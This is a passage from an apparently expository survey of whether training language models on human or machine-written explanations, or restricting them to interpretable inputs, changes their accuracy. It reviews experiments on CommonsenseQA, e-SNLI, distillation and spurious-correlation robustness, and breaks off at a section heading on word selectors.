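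Semenova and colleagues prove several versions of the claim. In the most basic version, the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are nearly optimal, a sample of 526 is enough to give a 99% chance that the best simple model performs close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the sample has to be 5,156. Real interpretable models are not a random sample, as they acknowledge. Another of their theorems drops that assumption but requires that similar models have similar losses and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it. These conditions are hard to check for most methods and datasets.

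An easier test, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends, is to run several different kinds of algorithm, such as boosted trees, logistic regression and neural networks. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simpler model may match them. This is a correlation that Semenova and colleagues found using decision trees and polynomial regression on datasets from a public repository. It is much weaker evidence about raw text and images, where a simple model may have no useful features to work with.

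### When human explanations help training

Extra supervision is perhaps the most intuitive reason to expect a gain, because people learn faster when a teacher explains. Hase and Bansal describe training as a search for the weights $\theta$ that are most probable given the inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X,Y) \propto p(Y \mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Explanations can enter this formula in three places. Joint training adds them as targets alongside $Y$, and explain-then-predict adds them as inputs alongside $X$. They can also change the prior $p(\theta)$, which expresses a preference for some weights over others. For example, training can penalise a network for relying on words that annotators did not highlight.

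To find out when explanations help, Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which they controlled what the explanations contained. Each input is a list of 20 integers, for example one beginning 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The first number, 962, is an index that stands for four other numbers: 80, 40, 17 and 27. The second number determines which two of them to compare. Here it is 1, so the task is to decide whether the list contains more 80s than 40s, while a 2 would mean comparing 17s with 27s in the same way. The explanation is the index with its four numbers. There were 5,000 training lists and 500 index values, so a model had ten examples from which to learn what each index stands for.

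RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached about 62% accuracy on this two-way choice without explanations. When Hase and Bansal added a system that retrieved explanations of other training examples and attached them to the input, accuracy rose above 98%. With ten times as much training data but no explanations, RoBERTa reached only 87%. It could in principle have learned the same rules without explanations, since the index determines the four numbers, but it would have had to infer each rule from ten examples. When there were only a few rules and many examples of each, RoBERTa inferred the rules from the lists and did as well as when it received the rule directly.

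From these experiments Hase and Bansal draw six conditions. The first is that the explanation and input together must let the model work out some hidden fact or rule better than the input alone. The other five concern whether a system can learn to retrieve and use explanations:

- Some easily computed feature must link explanations to new inputs. Without the index, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
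- An explanation of one example must be relevant to others.
- The classifier must be able to learn what the explanations mean. When they contained only the two numbers to count, which a person would find clearer, accuracy stayed at about 75%.
- The classifier must be reasonably good before the retrieval system starts to learn.
- The retrieval system must be reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn. Training both together from the start failed.

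The last two conditions are specific to retrieval. The others should matter for most models that learn from human explanations, and real explanations may not meet them. For example, one e-SNLI annotator wrote that not all babies are blonde. This is of little use for a pair of sentences about guitars, and a pretrained model has probably learned it already. Hase and Bansal found no significant gain on three real datasets. They expect models to need explanations less as they store more knowledge, but to make better use of them as they get better at interpreting text.

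### Predictions

If this theory is right, pipelines that hide the input from the predictor should usually score below a plain model of the same size and pretraining, and giving the predictor the input again should recover most of the lost accuracy. If such a pipeline still scores higher, it is probably because its explanation generator is stronger than the plain model. Using that generator as the plain model would test this.

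Training on human explanations should help most when examples are few and the explanations contain facts or rules the model has not learned. The gain should shrink with more labelled data and better pretraining. If it held steady with hundreds of thousands of examples, that would be evidence against the idea that explanations help mainly by reducing the need for labelled data.

Written reasoning should help more when a problem requires more steps that depend on earlier ones, and should help little with sentiment or object recognition. On problems with many such steps, filler of the same length should not produce the same gain. If it did, the benefit would have to come from something other than the content of the reasoning.

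Concept bottlenecks and word selectors should lose almost no accuracy when the concepts or selected words contain everything the task requires. The loss should be most visible when data are plentiful and the concepts or words omit something important. On tabular data where very different algorithms already perform about equally well, an interpretable model should come close to the best black box.

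## Commonsense question answering: training on human explanations

Commonsense questions are a good test of whether explanations can raise accuracy by supplying missing facts. In 2019 Rajani and colleagues reported that machine-written explanations raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 63.8% to 72.6%. On a harder version of the dataset, similar explanations lowered its accuracy by one point. Later experiments with tighter controls have found both gains and losses, and whether explanations help seems to depend mostly on how the network learns to use them.

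### The CoS-E dataset and the CAGE system

CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), the dataset Rajani and colleagues built on CommonsenseQA, covers 8,560 questions from version 1.0, which offers three answers to each question, and 10,962 from version 1.11, which offers five. Each question has one explanation, from a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The worker saw the correct answer before highlighting words and writing a justification. Automatic checks rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or only copied the question or a choice. The researchers also replaced formulaic explanations, such as ones stating that the answer was the only obvious option, with newly collected ones.

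In version 1.0, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. Many also mention wrong answers, because some workers argued by elimination.

In CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), GPT generates explanations for BERT. GPT's prompt is the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says". The prompt doesn't indicate which choice is correct, so GPT can also generate explanations for new questions. Most of the human explanations contain the answer, however, so learning to imitate them is partly learning to answer. Once fine-tuned, GPT generates an explanation of up to 20 tokens for every question, and BERT uses these explanations in both training and testing.

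Rajani and colleagues also tested a simpler use of the data, in which they gave BERT the human explanations during training but none at test time.

| Questions | BERT alone | Human explanations, training only | Generated explanations, training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, development set | 63.8% | 65.5% | 72.6% |
| Version 1.0, test set | not reported | 60.2% | 64.7% |
| Version 1.11, test set | 56.7% | 58.2% | 55.7% |

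Generated explanations gave the best result on version 1.0 and the worst on version 1.11. Rajani and colleagues contrasted their gain on version 1.0 with the slight drop in accuracy that explanations had caused on e-SNLI.

### How much of the gain comes from explaining

The paper's headline improvement of about ten points is from 54.8%, the previous best published score on the version 1.0 test set, to 64.7%. The earlier score came from GPT answering directly, without BERT, so the improvement is a fair measure of progress on the benchmark but doesn't isolate the effect of explaining.

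The 8.8-point gain on the development set is better evidence because both models use BERT as the classifier, but it may still overstate the effect. CAGE's accuracy fell by 7.9 points between the development and test sets, while that of the model given human explanations during training fell by 5.3. If BERT alone had also fallen by 5.3 points, it would have scored about 58.5% on the test set, and the gain would have been about six points.

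CAGE also had a second pretrained network. GPT scored only 54.8% on its own, so the gain does not come simply from replacing BERT with a stronger model. But two networks with different pretraining often do better together than either does alone, even if neither explains anything. Rajani and colleagues did not test for this effect with a control that gave BERT the answer GPT preferred but no explanation.

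The sampling error of each score is about 1.5 points, so chance is a less likely cause of the 8.8-point gain. Chance could easily account for the smaller differences in the table, including the 1.7-point gain from using human explanations only in training. The one-point loss on version 1.11 is also too small to show that generated explanations do harm. The large gain disappeared when the questions had five choices instead of three, and this change needs an explanation.

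Rajani and colleagues found many errors on version 1.11 in which GPT's explanation contained the right answer but BERT, the classifier, did not use it. For example, when asked where to store spare linens near one's socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, but BERT still did not choose "dresser drawers". BERT also confused choices with similar meanings, often on questions it had answered correctly when there were only three choices. Rajani and colleagues concluded that adding the explanation to the input may not be enough and that the classifier may need a more explicit way to attend to the relevant part.

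The explanations did not help on other datasets either. GPT, with no further training, wrote explanations for SWAG, where the task is to predict what happens next in a video, and for Story Cloze, where the task is to choose the right ending to a story. BERT then learned each task with these explanations. Its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze. The Story Cloze drop is about six questions out of 1,870. BERT was already accurate on both tasks, which left less room for a gain.

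### When people supply the explanation

To estimate how much a perfect explanation generator could add, Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the human explanations during both training and testing. The answer choices were always available.

| Input besides the choices | Accuracy on version 1.0, development set |
|---|---|
| Question | 63.8% |
| Highlighted words | 53.0% |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0% |
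| Human explanation | 84.5% |
| Question and human explanation | 89.8% |

Rajani and colleagues call the 89.8% an oracle result because the person who wrote each explanation had seen the correct answer, so it is not a fair score for a model. Even the highlighted words reveal something about the answer, because someone who knew it chose them.

They also tried keeping only the 23% of explanations that share no word with any answer choice. Accuracy was then 67.6%, nearly four points above BERT alone. This suggests that the explanations contain some useful facts, but that much of the 26-point gain comes from explanations that name a choice. Having fewer explanations probably also reduced the gain.

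People were worse than BERT at inferring answers from the explanations. When workers saw only a human explanation and the choices, they picked the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 84.5% for BERT. With generated explanations, they picked the same answer as the model 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three choices. Some workers may have been careless. BERT had also trained on thousands of the human explanations and may have learned annotators' habits, such as how they word an argument by elimination, that a person reading one explanation would not notice.

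Explanations can also mislead a classifier that depends on them. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to point away from the right answer, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. The plain model scored 50% on the same kind of questions. With so few questions, the ten-point advantage of good explanations is only five correct answers, but the fall from 30 correct answers to 15 is hard to attribute to chance.

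Recent language models behave similarly. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model ready-made reasoning for 150 commonsense questions. The model got 82% right when the reasoning was sound and 10% when it contained an inserted wrong answer. It repeated that wrong answer in 76% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 66%. Models therefore use the text they are given, but partly by copying the answer it contains.

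### The same test with one kind of network

Wiegreffe and colleagues built every model from T5-Base, which avoided the difference in pretraining between GPT and BERT. Besides the pipeline that hides the question, they trained a network that receives both the question and an explanation. Their reported differences imply the following scores on the development questions.

| What the answering network receives | Version 1.0 | Version 1.11 |
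|---|---|---|
| Question only (plain model) | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Explanation generated before any answer, without the question | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Question and explanation generated before any answer | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Question and explanation from a joint model that answers first | 63.0% | 55.7% |
| Question and human explanation | 90.4% | 80.8% |

Here generated explanations lowered scores by about 12 points on both versions, even though the answering network had the full question. Restoring the question recovered less than a quarter of the pipeline's loss, much less than the theory predicts.

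The likely reason is that the answering network was trained on human explanations, which tend to reveal the answer, and received machine-written ones only at test time. In CAGE, BERT was trained on explanations written by GPT, so it could learn how much to rely on them. This difference in training may matter more than the choice of network. The 12-point loss is therefore a reason for caution about training on human explanations and testing on generated ones, but it does not show that generated explanations must reduce accuracy.

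The joint model's explanations did less damage, probably because the model chose its answer before explaining it. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation generator needs to learn from both answers and explanations.

### Explanations that contrast two answers

An explanation that supports one answer may support another almost as well, so Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) used explanations that compare the choices directly in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*. If someone wants the sweeter snack from a bag of peanuts and raisins, for example, it helps to know that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet.

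Annotators explained the answers to 250 questions, and their most common phrasings became templates, such as "P are _ while Q are _". A pretrained network, T5 or BART, fills in the blanks for the two answers to a new question. Another, GPT2-XL, then calculates the probability of each answer's sentence together with the explanation, and the system adds up the results from all the templates. The network that fills in the blanks is not trained on human explanations, so any facts it supplies come from pretraining.

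The control was GPT2-XL scoring the answers without explanations. The tests were Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two things a sentence refers to, and PIQA, where it chooses the better of two ways to do something practical. The researchers also swapped the two answers within each explanation, so that peanuts became sweet and raisins salty. This swap should lower the model's accuracy if it uses the content of the explanation.

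| Input to GPT2-XL | Winogrande, untrained | Winogrande, fine-tuned | PIQA, untrained | PIQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% | 80.1% |
| With contrastive explanations | 60.3% | 79.6% | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| With the contrast reversed | 57.6% | 76.1% | 69.5% | 81.0% |

These explanations came from the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters compared with GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion, but a version with 770 million parameters gave most of the same gain. The gain was much smaller once GPT2-XL had trained on the task, and on Winogrande the gap between the two systems was larger when training data were scarce. Both results fit the idea that explanations help less when a model can learn what it needs from the training examples.

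Reversing the contrast lowered accuracy in every column, so GPT2-XL did use some of the content. But without task training, about half of the gain on Winogrande and nearly two-thirds of the gain on PIQA remained after the reversal. People judged that the reversed explanation made the other answer more likely in only 67% of Winogrande cases and 59% of PIQA cases, so some reversals probably changed little. Extra text on the right topic may also help GPT2-XL compare the answers even when the stated contrast is wrong.

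Human ratings also show that a correct answer after a generated explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is true. Paranjape and colleagues sampled explanations from questions that the system answered correctly and the control did not, where one would expect the best explanations. Judges considered only 43% of them factually correct on Winogrande and 39% on PIQA.

A different test showed that the explanations do contain relevant knowledge. The researchers hid the names of the two answers from a fine-tuned GPT2-XL, which reduced its accuracy on Winogrande to 63.2%. Adding explanations in which the names were also hidden raised it to 70.4%.

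The method helped little on CommonsenseQA itself. Because each question has five choices, Paranjape and colleagues had to compare the answers in ten separate pairs and take a vote. Accuracy without training rose from 37.2% to 38.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. An earlier method, in which the model asks and answers its own clarifying questions, lowered accuracy to 26.9%.

### Noisy explanations and added knowledge

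The modest gains may be partly due to the poor quality of CoS-E's explanations. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) describe many of them as low quality or nonsensical. One question asks what a girl thought boys had. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Another asks what to fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications". Each question has only one explanation, so no second annotator corrects mistakes like these.

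For *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2022), Majumder, Camburu and colleagues asked judges whether human explanations justified the answers. The judges gave a clear "yes" for 74.5% of the explanations in CoS-E, compared with 94.1% in e-SNLI.

The RExC system selects words from the question, passes them to a network trained to generate commonsense facts, and picks the most relevant facts. It then writes an explanation from these facts and the question, and predicts the answer from the question and the explanation. Training updates all the stages together except the fact generator, which stays fixed.

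RExC scored 83.6% on CoS-E, compared with 83.7% for the best model without explanations, 81.0% for the T5-based system of Narang and colleagues, and 72.1% for CAGE. Majumder and colleagues conclude that RExC closes the gap between explaining and non-explaining models. The top two scores are nearly equal, but the systems use different pretrained networks, so explaining may still lower accuracy. Most of the improvement over CAGE could also come from three years of better pretraining.

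The researchers also tested RExC with parts removed. Without the selected words and the outside facts, accuracy fell to 80.8%. When they instead removed the explanation writer and all training on human explanations, and used the selected facts as the explanation, accuracy was 83.1%. The outside facts and word selection therefore added about 2.8 points, and learning to write explanations like the human ones added about half a point. This fits the theory that explanations help mainly when they provide facts the network lacks.

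### Recent comparisons with matched models

Researchers now often train on explanations written by a large language model, which are cheaper than human ones. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) used reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on CommonsenseQA. The model scored 74.4% when it learned to write its reasoning before the answer, using 79 tokens on average. It scored 77.1% with CODI, a method that replaces written reasoning with a few internal vectors, in this case six. Shen, Yan and colleagues introduced the method in *CODI* (2025). The readable reasoning was thus slightly less useful to the model than a compressed form that people cannot read directly. The comparison has no model trained only on answers, so it doesn't show whether either kind of reasoning helped.

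Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) come closer to the ideal control in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned the same Qwen1.5 models with and without explanations and averaged three runs of each. One of their tasks was Chinese reading comprehension that requires common sense. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial language model, wrote the explanations. Like the CoS-E annotators, it was given the correct answer.

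| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.6% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Explanation, then answer | 41.3% | 68.3% | 85.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 50.6% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Answers and explanations with separate losses | 62.8% | 90.2% | 94.7% |

Writing the explanation first lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 21 points. Before any fine-tuning, asking this model to reason first had already lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 62.9%. Shi and colleagues examined cases that a model got wrong when it explained first but right when it answered directly. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, and few were mistakes in logic. An explanation that goes through the whole passage gives the model more chances to misread something it did not need.

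Putting the explanation after the answer also reduced accuracy, although the explanation could no longer mislead the model at test time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the way training averages the loss over all tokens. If the answer takes two tokens and the explanation 98, the answer makes up only 2% of the tokens in the average, and the model learns mostly to write explanations. Their solution is to train on answers and explanations as separate examples and average each loss separately:

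$$L = \frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\ell(y_t) + \frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\ell(r_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one token, and $T_y$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of answer tokens $y_t$ and explanation tokens $r_t$ in a batch. At test time the model answers without writing an explanation. A similar version that kept separate examples but pooled all the tokens into one average scored 82.9% at 7 billion parameters. The weighting of the loss is therefore a likely cause of much of the damage to performance, and it may also have contributed to the drop that Wiegreffe and colleagues found when they trained T5-Base to answer and explain together.

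With separate losses, training on explanations raised the smallest model's score by 6.2 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's by 0.7 and the largest model's by 0.3. The larger models had less room to improve because they already scored close to 90% or above when trained on answers alone.

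## Inference and text classification: training on human explanations

Explanations have less to add to natural language inference than to commonsense questions, because the two input sentences already contain most of what a model needs. Training a network to explain its labels has usually changed its accuracy on this task by less than a point, while forcing it to predict from the explanation alone has lowered accuracy by about two points. Larger gains have come from training small models on explanations generated by a very large language model.

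### What e-SNLI contains

Each example in SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In one example, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". The label is entailment, because someone leaning over a truck is touching it. The hypothesis "A man is asleep in bed" would contradict the premise, and "A man is repairing a truck" would be neutral, since he could be leaning over it for another reason.

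Camburu and colleagues hired online workers to explain the labels of all of the roughly 570,000 pairs. Workers saw the label, highlighted the words that mattered most, and then wrote an explanation that had to use at least half of the highlighted words. Training pairs have one explanation each, and validation and test pairs have three. Of the explanations, 11% followed an empty template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and the researchers collected new ones for those pairs.

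Many SNLI labels are easy to guess without the premise. Hypotheses that contain "nobody" or "sleeping", for example, are mostly contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels from hypotheses alone, and it got 66 of the first 100 test pairs right. A similar network trained to write explanations from hypotheses alone got only about seven right. Shortcuts that work for labels mostly fail for explanations, which is a reason to hope that learning to explain would make a network use both sentences.

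### Explaining alongside the label or before it

Camburu and colleagues compared their joint model with a plain model. An e-SNLI explanation averages about 12 tokens, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues, so its loss is much larger than the loss on a single label. The weight $\alpha$ offsets this difference, and validation accuracy was highest at $\alpha = 0.6$.

Camburu and colleagues also built two explain-then-predict pipelines, in which a separate classifier receives only the generated explanation. One pipeline uses attention, which lets the decoder draw on individual words in the two sentences.

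| Model | What the classifier receives | Test accuracy, five seeds (standard deviation) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | both sentences | 84.01% (0.25) | none written |
| Joint training | both sentences | 83.96% (0.26) | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict | explanation only | 81.59% (0.45) | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | explanation only | 81.71% (0.36) | 64.27% |

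Joint training made no measurable difference to accuracy. The pipelines lost 2.3 to 2.4 points, several times the variation between seeds. Unlike the jointly trained models, their classifiers do not receive the sentences. These classifiers reached 96.83% when given human explanations, so the weak point is the generator. If an explanation for a wrong label still leads to the right answer 10% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, the generator must have produced an explanation for the right label about 83% of the time. That is close to the plain model's accuracy, and the classifier's mistakes account for most of the remaining loss.

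The pipelines also wrote better explanations. One possible reason is that the classifier couldn't see the sentences. Another is that the pipelines' generators learned only to explain, and the researchers selected them by how well they predicted human explanations. They selected the joint model by label accuracy, so a joint model selected for its explanations might have explained better. Adding attention raised the share of correct explanations by 14 percentage points and barely changed label accuracy, so explanations can improve without making the labels less accurate.

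Camburu and colleagues graded only the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete arguments. The joint model's 34.68% is for the 80 pairs it labelled correctly. With so few cases, each percentage has a sampling error of about five points. The 30-point gap between the joint model and the attention pipeline is too large to be chance, but the intermediate gaps of about 15 points are less certain.

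Learning to explain affected what the joint model learned about sentences. Camburu and colleagues reused its sentence vectors in ten other language tasks without training the encoder further. The joint model was significantly better than the plain model on four measures and worse on one. A control that learned to reproduce the two sentences instead of explaining them was worse on six tasks and better on two, so the benefit came from the explanations and not from having a decoder. The benefit hardly carried over to MultiNLI, an inference dataset with more varied English, where accuracy was 57.16% compared with 57.00% for the plain model. Even when the joint model labelled a MultiNLI pair correctly, its explanation was right less than 2% of the time.

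### Looking up explanations of other examples

Hase and Bansal tested another use of human explanations. Their system retrieves explanations of training examples and adds them to each new input. After it worked well on an artificial task, they tried it on e-SNLI and on two datasets for relation extraction, the task of deciding how two things in a sentence are related, such as whether two people are spouses.

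| Dataset, full training set | RoBERTa alone | With retrieved explanations | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.06% | 91.41% | +0.35 (±0.79) |
| SemEval | 76.94% | 76.91% | −0.03 (±2.24) |
| TACRED | 88.29% | 88.59% | +0.30 (±0.71) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, nor are those with smaller training sets. The data are still consistent with a gain of up to about one point on e-SNLI. By comparison, doubling the labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the plain model's accuracy by 1.28 points.

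Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of their six conditions failed on these datasets, but their experiments do not show which. For TACRED and SemEval, I suspect the failed condition is that explanations must be relevant to other examples. TACRED has 169 explanations for 68,124 training sentences, and SemEval has 203 for 7,016, so many sentences probably have no relevant explanation. The explanations are also simple patterns, such as the phrase "'s husband" appearing between two names, which RoBERTa could learn from labelled sentences. In e-SNLI, every training pair has an explanation, but it usually concerns details of that pair or a fact that a pretrained network has already learned.

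### Larger pretrained networks

Narang and colleagues' WT5 is a version of the pretrained network T5 that writes a label and then an explanation. With 11 billion parameters, it scored 92.3% on e-SNLI, compared with a previous best of 91.6%. The earlier score came from a different network, so the 0.7-point improvement is not evidence that explaining helped.

Narang and colleagues ran a better test, keeping all the labels but removing most of the explanations. Accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant even with only 100 explanations. The network, labels and task stayed the same, so hundreds of thousands of additional explanations seem to have neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

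The closest comparison with a plain model is on MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. T5 with 11 billion parameters had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.6 without explaining its answers, and WT5 of the same size scored 86.6 with explanations. The plain score came from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for the one-point loss. On a sentiment dataset of film reviews, WT5 reached 99.0% accuracy. The previous best was 92.2%, but it dated from 2008, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of explaining.

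Explanation quality improved much more than accuracy. Judges accepted 90% of WT5's explanations on e-SNLI, compared with 78% of human explanations. They only had to decide whether an explanation supported the predicted label, which is a more lenient test than Camburu and colleagues' grading, but the improvement over the 2018 joint model is still large. A network with enough pretraining can apparently explain well while keeping access to the original sentences.

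Majumder and colleagues report gains in both predictions and explanations for RExC, their system that adds outside facts. The accuracy gain is over other explaining models: RExC scored 92.9% on e-SNLI, above WT5's 92.1% but below the 93.1% of the best model that did not explain. RExC scored 92.4% without training on human explanations and 92.2% without outside facts and word selection. These differences are all at most 0.8 points, and each score has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. Judges gave a clear "yes" to 93.9% of RExC's explanations and 82.7% of WT5's, but they saw only cases where the model had predicted correctly.

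The best evidence for a gain in both comes from e-SNLI-VE, a version of the task in which an image replaces the premise. RExC scored 80.8%, and the previous best system scored 79.5%. RExC's accuracy fell to 78.8% without human explanations and to 79.4% without outside facts and word selection, so both seem to have contributed. On three of the other four datasets, RExC came within 0.2 points of the best model that did not give explanations. It was 2.1 points behind on the fourth, a test of commonsense reasoning about images.

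### Learning from a larger model's explanations

In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used explanations in this way. They showed PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write explanations for the training data. A T5-Base student with 220 million parameters then learned two separate tasks. When the input began with a marker for "label", it had to give the label, and when the input began with a marker for "rationale", it had to write the explanation. Training minimised

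$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation task. At test time the student receives only the label marker and writes no explanation, so it costs no more to run than a plain model.

Hsieh and colleagues tested this on e-SNLI and on ANLI, a harder inference dataset built from examples that fooled existing models. All the student models in the table were trained on the same correct labels.

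| Training of the T5-Base student | e-SNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38% | 43.58% |
| PaLM's explanation and the label as one output | 88.88% | 43.50% |
| Separate tasks, explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.12% | 48.15% |
| Separate tasks, explanations from PaLM | 89.51% | 49.58% |

The six-point gain on ANLI is much larger than any of the gains on e-SNLI, and it disappeared when the student model had to generate the explanation and the label as one output. One likely reason is that explanation tokens then dominate the loss, a problem Shi and colleagues also found in 2025 with larger models. Another is that when the student generates the explanation first, a bad explanation can lead it to the wrong label.

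The separate tasks also reduced the need for labels. With an eighth of the e-SNLI training data or a quarter of ANLI's, the student outperformed one trained on all the labels without explanations. Explanations still added 1.1 points on e-SNLI with the full training set of about 549,000 pairs, where a shortage of labels should no longer matter. The most likely reason is that PaLM's text contains knowledge that neither the labels nor the student's pretraining supplied, and the smaller gains from the 20-billion-parameter teacher support this. The model trained without explanations may also have had room to improve for other reasons. Narang and colleagues' T5-Base scored 90.9% on e-SNLI, so a different training recipe or different starting weights can matter as much as the explanations.

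### Why an explanation can help without being written at test time

A label gives a network very little to learn from. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) uses the example of a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster. The label is just "B", and a network can arrive at it for a bad reason. If the network must also predict an explanation about bodybuilders' strength, training also corrects its predictions of words like "strength" and "throw". To predict those words, it has to represent the question in a way that takes strength into account, and it can use the same representation to choose the label. Because training has already changed the weights, the network does not need to write the explanation at test time to benefit.

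Wadhwa and colleagues tested this idea by training three student models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on explanations from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They evaluated the students on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities). The experiments are relevant to any task in which a student learns from explanations, although they did not test inference. The table gives the average accuracy of the three students.

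| What the student learns to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Explanation, then label | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Label, then explanation | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Scrambled explanation, then label | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Label, then scrambled explanation | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Label, then 15 key words from the explanation | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
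| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

Every student model did better on every dataset when the explanation came after the label rather than before it. Because the label is written first, this gain cannot come from reasoning before the answer. The student models also reached high confidence in the correct label at earlier layers.

When the explanation came before the label, scrambling its words greatly reduced accuracy. On QuaRel, which offers two choices, accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the students often failed to reach a valid answer. When the explanation came after the label, scrambling made almost no difference. The words still had to connect the question to the answer, since words that were merely similar to the label gave no benefit. Wadhwa and colleagues picked the 15 key words by measuring each word's influence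 on the label in a trained model. Words that people picked were less useful, with an average accuracy of 73.4% on QuaRel, so the most useful training text is not always the best explanation for a person to read.

Writing the label first can lower accuracy, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiments when the label and explanation shared one averaged loss. Wadhwa and colleagues found a gain, but the two studies used different models, tasks and explanations, so it is hard to say which difference was decisive. Wadhwa and colleagues say they have ruled out some possible causes of the gain but have not fully worked out its mechanism.

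### Misleading cues

A model can score well on SNLI by using cues such as the word "sleeping" and then fail on pairs where those cues suggest the wrong label. Human explanations give proper reasons for a label, so training on them might reduce this reliance. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this idea by training more than 700 models from six pretrained networks, with and without explanations. The models trained to explain wrote the label before the explanation. For the inference task, the training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, with five seeds for each setting.

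Their tests included ordinary SNLI pairs and several sets designed to expose shortcuts. In one, people had edited sentences to change the correct label. Another, HANS, contains hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but don't always follow from it. The researchers also picked out "hard" SNLI test pairs in which common cues point to the wrong label. The results below are for BART-large, a pretrained network, with 1,000 training pairs.

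| Test | Labels only | Change with explanations | Change with explanations from other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Edited pairs | 71.20% | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18% | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| "Hard" SNLI pairs | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |

Explanations from other pairs lowered accuracy on every test except HANS, where all the models were close to guessing. The benefit therefore depends on the explanations' content rather than on having more text to predict. This fits Wadhwa and colleagues' results, because a scrambled explanation still contains words relevant to its question, while an explanation of another pair usually does not.

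With more training data, the advantage shrank or reversed. Explanation training made most of the BART and GPT-2 models, but not BART-large, worse on several of the robustness tests for inference. T5's results were mixed. Larger versions of the same network generally benefited more. On commonsense questions, the effects were less consistent and often within the margin of error. With 1,000 of these questions as training data, explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

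Ross and colleagues conclude that training a model to explain itself can make it rely more on misleading cues. Hase and Bansal's artificial task suggests one reason why explanations may fail to prevent this. When a misleading feature always agreed with the true one in training, the network did not learn to prefer the true feature, even when the explanations contained it. A network has to know how to interpret an explanation before it can use the explanation to choose between features, and it cannot learn this from examples in which the two features always agree.

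Other studies have been more favourable. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) cites work by Ludan and colleagues that found fine-tuning on explanations made models more robust to misleading cues. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on data with strong misleading correlations and tested them on clean data. Its method, which supplies the true reasons during training, was more accurate than every alternative tested, including training without explanations, on all three datasets and at every training size. These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, who tested explanations only as text for the model to write after its label.

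## Models that predict only from the words they select

A word selector is trained on the same labels as a plain model, so any difference in their accuracy comes from hiding most of the text from the predictor, not from extra human data. On sentiment tasks, this has lowered accuracy by one to sixteen points, depending heavily on how the system chooses the words. High accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a selector that processes the whole text can encode the answer in its choice of words.

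### Learning which words to keep

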